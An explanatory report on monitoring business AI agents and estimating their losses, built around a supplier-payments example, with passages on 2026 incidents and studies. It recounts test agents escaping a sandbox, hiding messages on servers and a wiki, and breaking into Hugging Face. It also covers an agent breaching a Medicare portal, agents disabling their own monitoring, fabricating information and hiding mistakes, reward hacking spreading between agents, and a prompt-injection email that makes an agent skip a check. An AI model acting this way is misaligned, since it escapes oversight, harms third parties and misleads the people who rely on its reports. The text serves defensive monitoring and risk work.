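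TrajAD is designed to check an agent's session at fixed intervals and, if it finds an error, stop the agent and restore the state before the bad step. This works well for a draft document, but restoring the program's earlier state doesn't bring back money that the agent paid between two checks. For payments, the company should instead run the check whenever the agent tries to pay, and block the payment until the monitor has finished.

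The agent then has to wait. A half-second check before each payment would hardly matter, but the same check on all 200 calls of a long coding session would add 100 seconds. A monitor can save some time by reading the early steps while the agent is busy. The payments agent waits 4.1 seconds for the verification agent, which is probably long enough for the monitor to read the invoice and the email, leaving only the reply and the payment request to check at the end.

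False positives also do more harm when the monitor blocks actions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would hold up about 100 legitimate payments a month, and it would interrupt more sessions if it also checked the other calls. For the payments agent, it makes sense for simple rules to block payments that go to unknown accounts or lack a confirmed check. The classifier or language model should run after each session, while there is still a chance of recalling the money.

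## How security teams use agent records and what they have caught and missed

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. In most large companies, a security team reviews the alerts in the SIEM and decides which to investigate.

### One alert from the payments agent

Suppose the supplier-payments agent pays a supplier $8,400 at 02:14. The gateway lets the payment through because the account is in the supplier database. But the verification agent never confirmed the account, so a sequence rule raises an alert.

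On its own, this could easily be a glitch, such as a timeout at the verification company. To find out, an analyst searches the SIEM for other events that share a detail with the payment.

| Time | Event | Log | Linking detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | The agent pays a new account after reading an email claiming that the check is complete | Agent trace and text store | Conversation ID |
| 00:40 | A clerk's login adds that account to the supplier's record | Database changes | Keyed hash of the account number |
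| 00:36 | The same login exports the full supplier list | Data access | Clerk's user ID |
| 00:31 | The clerk's login connects from an unfamiliar country | Identity provider | Clerk's user ID |
| 00:29 | A second employee's login connects from the same network address | Identity provider and network | Network address |

The glitch now looks like a stolen login, a fraudulent change of bank details and an email written to make the agent skip its check. The second employee's login was probably stolen too. The analyst needed the hash to get from the first row to the second.

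The logs should also use the same time zone. An event at 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra is dated 18 June in UTC, so a search by date can miss part of an incident. As with traces, the SIEM should store a link to the email rather than its text.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. The monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 109 alerts a month, 9 of them real. At 15 minutes per alert, triage would take about 27 hours a month. It makes sense to start with payments that the bank can still recall, whatever order the alerts came in.

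### Naming the threat

The analyst then labels the case, ideally with names that other companies use. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATLAS of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for agentic applications. The email in the example would be "LLM Prompt Injection" in ATLAS and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the OWASP list. The stolen login is a much older technique, which ATLAS lists as "Valid Accounts".

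Both lists suit attacks better than accidents. For example, an agent accidentally paying the same invoice twice has no obvious category in ATLAS. Most of the harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues sorted had no attacker. The company should therefore add its own labels for accidents, or its most common problem may be recorded as "other".

### Stopping the damage

The payments agent runs about 14 sessions an hour, so each hour of delay could allow another 14 payments. The session that triggered the alert has already ended, so the team has to pause the agent itself. The team should also call the bank, disable both employees' logins, end their open sessions, and restore the supplier's old bank details. Then it should look for other payments to accounts that were changed through either login. Nobody can undo the export of the supplier list, so the suppliers may need a warning.

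Security teams can easily destroy evidence by rebuilding a machine before copying its records. It is also easy to restart an agent without checking what it had already done, in which case it may repeat an action such as paying an invoice.

### Turning cases into intelligence

After three months, the team would have about 27 confirmed cases and could look for patterns. Suppose that in 6 of them someone had changed the supplier's bank details less than a day before the payment. The team could write a rule that holds any such payment until somebody phones the supplier, then test it on the three months of stored records before switching it on. If the rule would have held 30 payments, 6 of them bad, its precision would be 20%, compared with 8% for the general monitor. The team would have to make ten phone calls a month, which seems like little work.

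Stored records also let the team search past activity for an attack it has only just learned about. Another company may warn the team, usually by sharing indicators of compromise, details such as an account name, network address or file hash that connect an event to a known attack. The payments company could send its bank the fraudster's account number, and send other customers of the same supplier the address the email came from, without sharing the rest of the session.

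### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about monitoring its own agents, though much of it concerns things that went wrong. Before the summer of 2026, the company was already examining its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The Hugging Face break-in came from a research workload, where models are in training or under test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the break-in that this monitoring focused less on research workloads than on employees' use of coding agents.

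OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a change in how the company monitors long sessions. Employees had been trying out a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it did things that earlier tests had not revealed, such as publishing a result on a public website when its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time. The company paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

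OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because OpenAI gives no count of the replays, no detection rate and no false-positive rate. It has been tuning the system to interrupt people less, so false alarms were presumably a nuisance. In one of the misses rated low-severity, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason, which many security teams would rate as more severe. A quiet few weeks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the company may not know about serious cases that the monitor missed.

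By the autumn the system had grown, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20%. A company whose agent handles short invoices would pay far less in total, but might well spend a similar share on monitoring.

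### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find material there to help with the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

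| Date | What the agents did | What people or monitors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other messages on a shared software server, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert led staff to discover that agents had administrator control; they took the server offline and revoked credentials |
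| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 to 9 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | Network controls blocked one attempt before an agent got around them |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
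| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 20 July | | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The first automated alert came two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but they let the test continue. The mistake was understandable, because a network scan is roughly what one expects during a hacking test, so an alert about it looks like a false positive. The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it fixed only the flaw the agents had used and left them free to look for another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although the responders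 in June had already found the message board.

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from noise in its security telemetry, and a combination of several signals exposed an attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack commands from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own servers instead. Any company that plans to investigate incidents this way should test its chosen model on real attack records beforehand.

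Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow paging may have delayed its response.

The two companies held matching evidence for several days without knowing it. When they compared notes on 20 July, the stolen credentials OpenAI had found included some that Hugging Face had already replaced, and one of OpenAI's server names appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July contained no indicators of compromise. If it had included that server name, OpenAI might have recognised it four days sooner. A company may have good reasons not to publish such details during an investigation, but it can still send them privately to the owner of any server it finds in its logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later contributed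 to Hugging Face's 23-page postmortem.

Cleaning up took longer than making the connection. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all workloads using that family of models, but it found one more version on 29 July. A company with only one agent to stop should be able to stop it in minutes if it knows where the agent runs.

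OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. A response within these time limits would be far too slow to block a supplier payment, but it could leave time to recall one.

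### The Medicare portal

The second case involved an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute at around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

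Nobody seems to have noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

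Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and how it handled its response.

Without the stored records, OpenAI might never have found the breach. But the longest delay, up to 54 days, came before anyone looked at the right records, and another 29 days passed between OpenAI documenting the incident and sending the email. The payments company could shorten this sort of delay by agreeing with its bank and the verification company on an address that reaches a person on duty rather than a public inbox.

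### Did automated detection find anything?

TNW argues that OpenAI and Anthropic found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and "not once by automated detection". Its main example is a German wiki for programmers that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Two outside researchers found the activity, which dated back to May, by searching the web in late August. TNW also notes that Anthropic made its own disclosures after auditing 141,006 evaluation runs. The Medicare breach also fits this pattern.

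The claim is wrong if it covers all of the laboratories' incidents in 2026. Automated tools raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July at OpenAI, and the last alert led to the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own system had already flagged the intrusion.

Monitoring also clearly succeeded outside the laboratories, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing models from OpenAI and another developer on simulated networks with internet access switched on. According to OpenAI (2026), security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test's limits, 2 of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar case at Irregular, a testing company, an agent attacked a real website because the name of a fictional target matched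 a real domain. This case is less useful as evidence because OpenAI does not explain how Irregular discovered the attack.

| Case | Began | Recognised | Next organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, at most 5 days later | |
| Hugging Face break-in, by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July, 9 days later | Hugging Face, the same day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | Services Australia, 83 days after the breach |
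| UK AISI tests | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July, at most 3 days later | OpenAI, 6 days after detection |

A weaker version of TNW's claim holds. The alerts at OpenAI and AISI came from a network scan, an outage, odd account activity and unusual data transfers, not from a monitor reading what the agents wrote. Ordinary security tools can catch an agent that breaks into systems, because a break-in causes unusual activity on networks and accounts. They would do little to catch a payments agent that sends money to the wrong supplier through the proper service.

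OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI improved its methods with this incident in mind, and it does not say how many harmless sessions the monitor would have flagged. If false alarms had paged the team every night for a month, the team might have responded to this page as it did to the alert of 27 June.

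Agents themselves can also cause monitoring to fail. Some have fabricated information, concealed mistakes or weakened the systems monitoring them, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). This is another reason to keep the monitor and its records where the agent cannot change them.

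### How much of this applies to an ordinary company

These incidents happened in research environments, some under extreme conditions. In the hacking tests, the agents' job was to break into computers, some tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers get. In a later experiment, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and controls it uses in its products. That experiment was preliminary and OpenAI ran it on its own models, but the number of incidents at a laboratory is still not a reliable forecast for ordinary business use, such as in an accounts department.

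The Medicare agent ran without the usual safeguards, but the case is harder to dismiss because the task, researching medical spending, is one a consultancy might routinely give an agent.

The human mistakes could recur at other companies more easily than the technical ones. Many companies let several agents share one credential, as OpenAI did on the server where its agents first left messages. At any company, an on-call analyst can dismiss an alert because it looks routine, or a warning can sit unread in an inbox.

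It is also hard to tell from published cases how well monitoring works, because nobody can calculate a detection rate from the cases companies choose to publish. If the payments company's monitor stops a fraudulent payment, the company has little reason to announce it, while a break-in at another organisation tends to come out eventually, so successes are probably under-reported. But companies also keep failures quiet when they can. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose such incidents, and was released with the first six reports. Forlini points out that the framework is voluntary and that there is no industry-wide standard for what a developer must disclose.

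The payments company can instead measure its own detection rate. Over a few months, it could send its agent 20 fake invoices, each requesting payment into an account the company secretly controls, without telling the analysts which are fake. If the team stops or recalls 17 of the payments, its detection rate is 85%, with a plausible range of 62% to 97%. The company can also measure how long it took someone to act on each alert.

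## Estimating how often agents cause losses and how large they are

Suppose that in a year the payments company's analysts confirm 108 bad sessions among the monitor's alerts. If the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, there were about 120 in all. From this count alone, the finance director can't work out how much money to set aside or whether a new safeguard is worth its price.

### Why a score out of 100 is not a measure of risk

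A dashboard might give the supplier-payments agent a risk score of 72 out of 100, made up of 30 points for its permission to pay, 25 for reading email from strangers and 17 for recent alerts. The score has no unit, so if a new gateway rule lowers it to 66, nobody can tell from it whether the rule saves $5,000 a year or $50,000. The score would also stay at 72 if the agent's workload doubled, although the agent's losses would probably about double. Scores can't be added across agents either, so two agents that score 40 are not necessarily as risky together as one that scores 80.

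*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for ranking risks, using the example of an agent that makes phone calls for its user. An analyst lists the ways a call could start, marks which of them satisfy indicators such as privacy and auditability, and gives each an overall risk level. The analyst then uses the level to choose a response, from avoiding the riskiest events to accepting the least risky. This is quick, and it may well show an analyst where to look first. But the method doesn't record how often a call goes wrong or how much is lost when it does, so a trivial daily mistake could get the same risk level as a ruinous one that happens once a decade. The paper also describes mathematical methods, which can include both frequency and size of loss.

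A score is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, because no year's events could show that a 72 should have been a 50. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which mainly concerns threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, makes a similar point about predictions expressed in words. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, somebody will review the model, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

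### Multiplying frequency by severity

The main alternative in information security is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, one of two standards that set out the method, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. A threat event is an action that could cause a loss, including an honest mistake. FAIR calls the share of threat events that do cause a loss "vulnerability", which is a narrower meaning than the word usually has in security. The calculation is

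losses a year = threat events a year × share that end in a loss

expected annual loss = losses a year × average cost of a loss

For the payments agent, the threat events are the 120 bad sessions. If 5% of them end in a loss, there are 6 losses a year. At an average of $40,000 each, the expected annual loss is $240,000. The other 114 sessions are near misses, in which the gateway refused the payment, the bank returned the money or a clerk spotted the mistake in time.

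The payments company could skip the first line and count its losses directly. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, the companion standard, recommends this when good loss records exist. It recommends starting from threat events when such records don't exist or controls have changed, which is the case at most companies with agents. The payments company also gets twenty bad sessions for every loss, so it can learn about bad sessions much faster than about losses.

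The 120 sessions should be split into separate calculations, because a duplicate payment and a stolen supplier list have very different costs. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* suggests using the OWASP risk categories to define separate scenarios, and estimating the number of attempted attacks from a company's open vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. This could help before an agent goes live, but once the company has a year of session records, its own count of attempts is better evidence.

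The cost of a loss also needs breaking down. FAIR has six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. The payments company's average of $40,000 might consist of these:

| Cost | Form of loss | Average per loss |
|---|---|---|
| Money the bank cannot recover | Replacement | $25,000 |
| Investigators, lawyers and staff time | Response | $9,000 |
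| Paying suppliers by hand while the agent is off | Productivity | $3,000 |
| Claims from suppliers: a 10% chance of $30,000 | Fines and judgments | $3,000 |

The last row is what FAIR calls a secondary loss, which comes from other people's reactions to the original loss. Companies easily forget secondary losses, and The Open Group says that many count only the losses that are easy to measure, such as staff hours and equipment.

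### What telemetry can and cannot supply

Agent records are good for the frequency half of the calculation.

| Input | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 120,000 a year, and whether the number is rising | Agents missing from the inventory |
| Permissions used | Which tools the agent called, and for what amounts | What its unused permissions would allow |
| Alert outcomes | 108 confirmed bad sessions | Bad sessions that the monitor missed |
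| Near misses | Which safeguard prevented each loss | Whether it will work next time |

The company has to correct for the sessions the monitor missed, and that correction is uncertain. If the company's only evidence about the monitor were a test with 20 fake invoices, which gave a plausible range of 62% to 97% for the detection rate, the true number of bad sessions could be anywhere from about 111 to 174.

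*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that the authority a company gives an agent affects both how often claims arise and how large they are, and that underwriters should ask about this authority rather than whether the company uses AI. But a log of which permissions have been used is a poor guide to the worst case. At PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the production data, a log of how people had used the access token might have shown only changes to web domains.

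Telemetry reveals almost nothing about the size of a loss. A trace can show that an agent exposed a supplier list, but not what the list is worth to a competitor or what a court would award the suppliers. The company has to get those estimates from its finance staff and lawyers. The company also can't learn about rare disasters from a year of telemetry in which none occurred.

Outside data doesn't fill the gap yet. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of pricing insurance from agents' traces, had to take its loss sizes from scenarios because no systematic history of agent insurance claims exists. It used records of cyber losses and software failures to check that those sizes were realistic, but not to estimate how often agents fail. This approach seems sensible for any company, because a bad payment loses the same amount whether an agent or a clerk sends it, but there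 is little reason to think that agents make bad payments as often as clerks do.

### From an average to a range of outcomes

A company with an expected loss of $240,000 won't necessarily lose about that much in a typical year, because most losses from information systems are small and a few are enormous. The Open Group describes the typical distribution of these losses as having a "fat tail" and suggests using a lognormal distribution for such costs, in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve.

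Suppose the median loss is $10,000 and sigma, the spread of the logarithms, is 1.665. The average is then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = $10,000 × e^1.386 = $40,000

so the average is four times the median, and about 80% of losses cost less than the average. Nine losses in ten fall between roughly $650 and $155,000. A company can also work the other way. If its staff can agree on a range that should contain 90% of losses, sigma is the logarithm of the top divided by the bottom, divided by 3.29.

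If losses occur independently at a steady rate of 6 a year, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If each loss has a chance q of exceeding some threshold, the chance of at least one loss that large in a year is 1 − e^(−6q).

| Threshold | Chance that a single loss exceeds it | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| $100,000 | 8.3% | 39% |
| $1 million | 0.28% | 1.7% |

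Losses above $100,000 make up only a twelfth of all losses but about 61% of the expected cost. Losses above $1 million occur once every 59 years on average but still account for nearly 14% of the expected cost. A company that calculated its average cost from a few ordinary years would therefore probably underestimate it.

FAIR analysts usually estimate a year's total losses by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws the number of losses in the year from the Poisson distribution, say five. It then draws a cost for each, perhaps $2,300, $9,800, $14,000, $41,000 and $120,000, and adds them up to get $187,100. It repeats this thousands of times. With the payments company's figures, about 70% of simulated years would cost less than $240,000, and roughly 5% would cost more than $700,000.

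The result depends heavily on sigma, which is hard to estimate. If sigma were 2 and the median stayed at $10,000, the expected annual loss would rise to about $443,000, and the yearly chance of a loss above $1 million would rise from 1.7% to 6.2%. Six losses a year are far too few to distinguish a sigma of 2 from one of 1.665.

### How little a quiet month proves

Six losses a year is an average of half a loss a month. The chance of a month with no losses is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the company should expect more months without losses than with them. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance of a month with no losses would still be 37%, so a manager who relaxes the controls after one such month is acting on very weak evidence.

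The rule of three gives the highest loss rate that is still plausible after a clean record. If each session has a chance p of causing a loss, the chance of no losses in n sessions is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is 3, so with 95% confidence

p is at most 3/n

After 10,000 sessions without a loss, the probability p of a loss in any one session could still be 3 in 10,000. At 120,000 sessions a year, that would mean 36 losses, costing $1.44 million at $40,000 each. To show with the same confidence that it has no more than 6 losses a year, the company would need 60,000 sessions without a loss, or six months' worth. It also has to know that those sessions caused no losses, because a wrong payment that nobody has noticed looks the same as a correct one.

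Counting near misses gives a much narrower estimate from the same month. If the company found 10 bad sessions that month, the true monthly average is probably between 4.8 and 18.4. Multiplying by 12 and by the 5% that end in a loss gives between 3 and 11 losses a year, instead of between 0 and 36. However, the 5% has to come from a longer period and is itself uncertain. With 6 losses from 120 bad sessions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

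### When past data goes stale

These calculations assume that next year's agent will behave like last year's. A provider can release a new model version at any time, and the company may add a tool or rewrite the agent's instructions. In the rebuilt incidents described in the first section, five models caused harm at rates from 18% to 33% in the same situations, so a change of model alone could nearly double or nearly halve the losses.

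*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, argues that loss data on agents becomes outdated within months, because the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months and companies find new uses for them about as quickly. Frequency and severity may also be moving in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues warn that the incident data is noisy and mixes very different things, which is a good reason not to apply the 80% fall to any particular agent. A company that did so might lower its estimate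 of frequency too far, even as its agent gained access to systems where mistakes cause larger losses.

Suppose the payments company's provider changes the model and the next month has 20 bad sessions instead of the usual 10. If the true average were still 10, the chance of seeing 20 or more would be only 0.35%, so something has probably changed. The chance of seeing 14 or more would be 14%, so with 14 bad sessions it would be too early to say. The company could not have detected the change from its losses, because doubling them would only raise the average from half a loss a month to one.

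The company can still use the old data by giving it less weight. It might count all of last year as one month of data, or 10 bad sessions in 10,000, and add the new month's 20 in 10,000. That gives 30 in 20,000, or 180 bad sessions a year, 9 losses and an expected annual loss of $360,000. The choice of weight is a judgement, and the company should write down its reasons. The company can also run the new version on copies of last year's bad sessions, with a dummy payment service, before letting it handle real money.

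A new tool is harder to account for because it can create a kind of loss that has never happened before. If the agent can now edit suppliers' bank details, last year's average loss of $40,000 is a poor guide to what a mistake will cost.

### Losses that arrive together

FAIR assumes that its risk factors are independent. This works well enough for clerks who each make their own typing errors, but less well for agents, which may all run on one model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and Zhu notes that reusing a model can turn a seemingly local risk into losses in many places at once. If a fraudster finds wording that makes the payments agent skip its bank check, the same wording will probably work on the next invoice, and perhaps on other companies' agents.

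If the company's losses come in groups of six, with one group a year on average, the expected annual loss is still $240,000.

| | Independent losses | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses a year | 6 | 6 |
| Month with no loss | 61% | 92% |
| Year with no loss | 0.2% | 37% |
| Year with 12 or more losses | 2% | 26% |

A company in the right-hand column could easily have a year with no losses and then lose twice the average the next year. The rule of three would also mislead the company, because the rule assumes independent sessions, and 10,000 loss-free sessions from one quiet period are not independent.

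The company can check its records to see whether bad sessions are independent. If they are, and they average 10 a month, the variance of the monthly counts should also be about 10. A variance of 40 over a year would suggest that bad sessions come in groups or that the underlying rate keeps changing.

#### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

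When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared file of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the file also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

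These rates make a large difference to a risk estimate. If ten agents each cheat 7% of the time when working alone and act independently, the chance that five or more cheat on the same task is about 1 in 3,000. But the chance that at least one cheats is 52%, and if the others see its work accepted and copy it 94% of the time, nearly all of them will cheat. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that every other agent sees the cheat before finishing its own work.

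The evidence that agents copy cheats is strong, because many of the experiments changed only one thing, such as the label on the cheat. It is much less clear how far this applies elsewhere. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The headline figures also make the spread look more automatic than it was, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

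For supplier payments, the equivalent would be a shared record in which one session skips the bank check, the payment goes through and the system marks it "completed". Sessions that can't read each other's work can't copy it. Written notes seem less dangerous than such a record. A fresh agent given only an earlier agent's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

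#### Teams that check less than one agent would

When several agents check the same work, a company can multiply their miss rates to estimate what share of mistakes gets past all of them, but the estimate is right only if each agent checks as carefully as it would alone. For example, if the payments agent and the verification agent each miss one bad account in ten, the estimate is that one in a hundred gets past both.

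Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents working in teams are often misaligned. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target in the instructions, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

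Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points better than a team on average. Much of the gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem to another. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. The gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification brought the results back to the single-agent level.

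A company therefore can't estimate a team's failure rate from tests of its members or from a different team task. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a trade-off, so the gaps may differ in size when agents pay invoices. It is better to test the payments agent and the verification agent together, by sending bad accounts through the whole process and counting how many get paid.

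### The case against putting a number on it

One objection is that the $240,000 looks like an accounting figure but is calculated from guesses. The 5% comes from six losses, the $40,000 depends on a sigma that nobody can estimate precisely, and the agent may change next month. A manager who sees the figure might cancel a $250,000 safeguard, which a vague warning would not have led anyone to do.

The Open Group criticises tools that are "deceptively precise". It recommends giving ranges wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time, and never reporting more precision than the inputs support. If the payments company had data on only last year's six losses, its range for the expected annual loss would be roughly $65,000 to $900,000, even if it knew sigma exactly.

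That range is wide, but it can help the company decide whether to buy a safeguard, which the score of 72 could not. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year and halves the losses pays for itself if the expected annual loss is above $60,000, and the whole range is above that. One that costs $200,000 a year and has the same effect needs an expected loss above $400,000. That figure falls within the range, so the company should get better data before it decides.

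People tend to make their ranges too narrow, but they can learn to do better. The Open Group recommends an exercise in which an analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls within the range and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

The company can then test its forecasts. With an average of 10 bad sessions a month, it could predict between 5 and 15 each month and should be right about 92% of the time. Four months outside that range in one year would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the company would then need to fix the model. The best argument for using numbers is that the company can improve its estimate each time it turns out to be wrong.

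The argument is much weaker for disasters, because no company can wait 59 years to check its figure for losses above $1 million. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Trout and colleagues offer a more hopeful precedent from nuclear power. Early insurers had very little data but estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. This shows that a rough estimate can be good enough to price a rare disaster, but it is only one case, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. Reactors also change little for decades, while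 the payments agent may be running on a different model by spring.

The objection therefore seems right about the tail but mostly wrong about the rest. The payments company could reasonably report about 120 bad sessions a year as a measurement, and an expected annual loss in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars as an estimate with a wide range. It should present the 1.7% chance of a million-dollar loss as the result of an assumption about sigma, next to the 6.2% that a slightly different assumption would give. It should also write a separate scenario for any disaster that could threaten its survival, starting from the agent's permissions and the payment limits, because the loss history will contain no information about such an event.

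## Deciding when to review, restrict or insure an agent's actions

The payments company now expects its agent to cause about $240,000 in losses a year. It can have people check payments before they go out, limit what the agent can do, or pay an insurer to cover part of the losses. It will probably do some of each, and the estimate helps it decide how much.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when the loss the company expects it to prevent is larger than its cost:

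chance that the session is bad × average loss from a bad session × share of that loss the review prevents > cost of the review

A bad session has a 5% chance of causing a $40,000 loss, so it costs the company $2,000 on average. The monitor flags 90% of bad sessions. Suppose 7 in 9 of those alerts arrive before the payment goes out, and a 15-minute review at $60 an hour always identifies a bad payment. Reviews then prevent 70% of losses (0.9 × 7/9), and the expected annual loss falls from $240,000 to $72,000.

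That saves $168,000 a year before the cost of the reviews, which depends almost entirely on the monitor's false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Alerts a year | Cost of reviews | Net saving |
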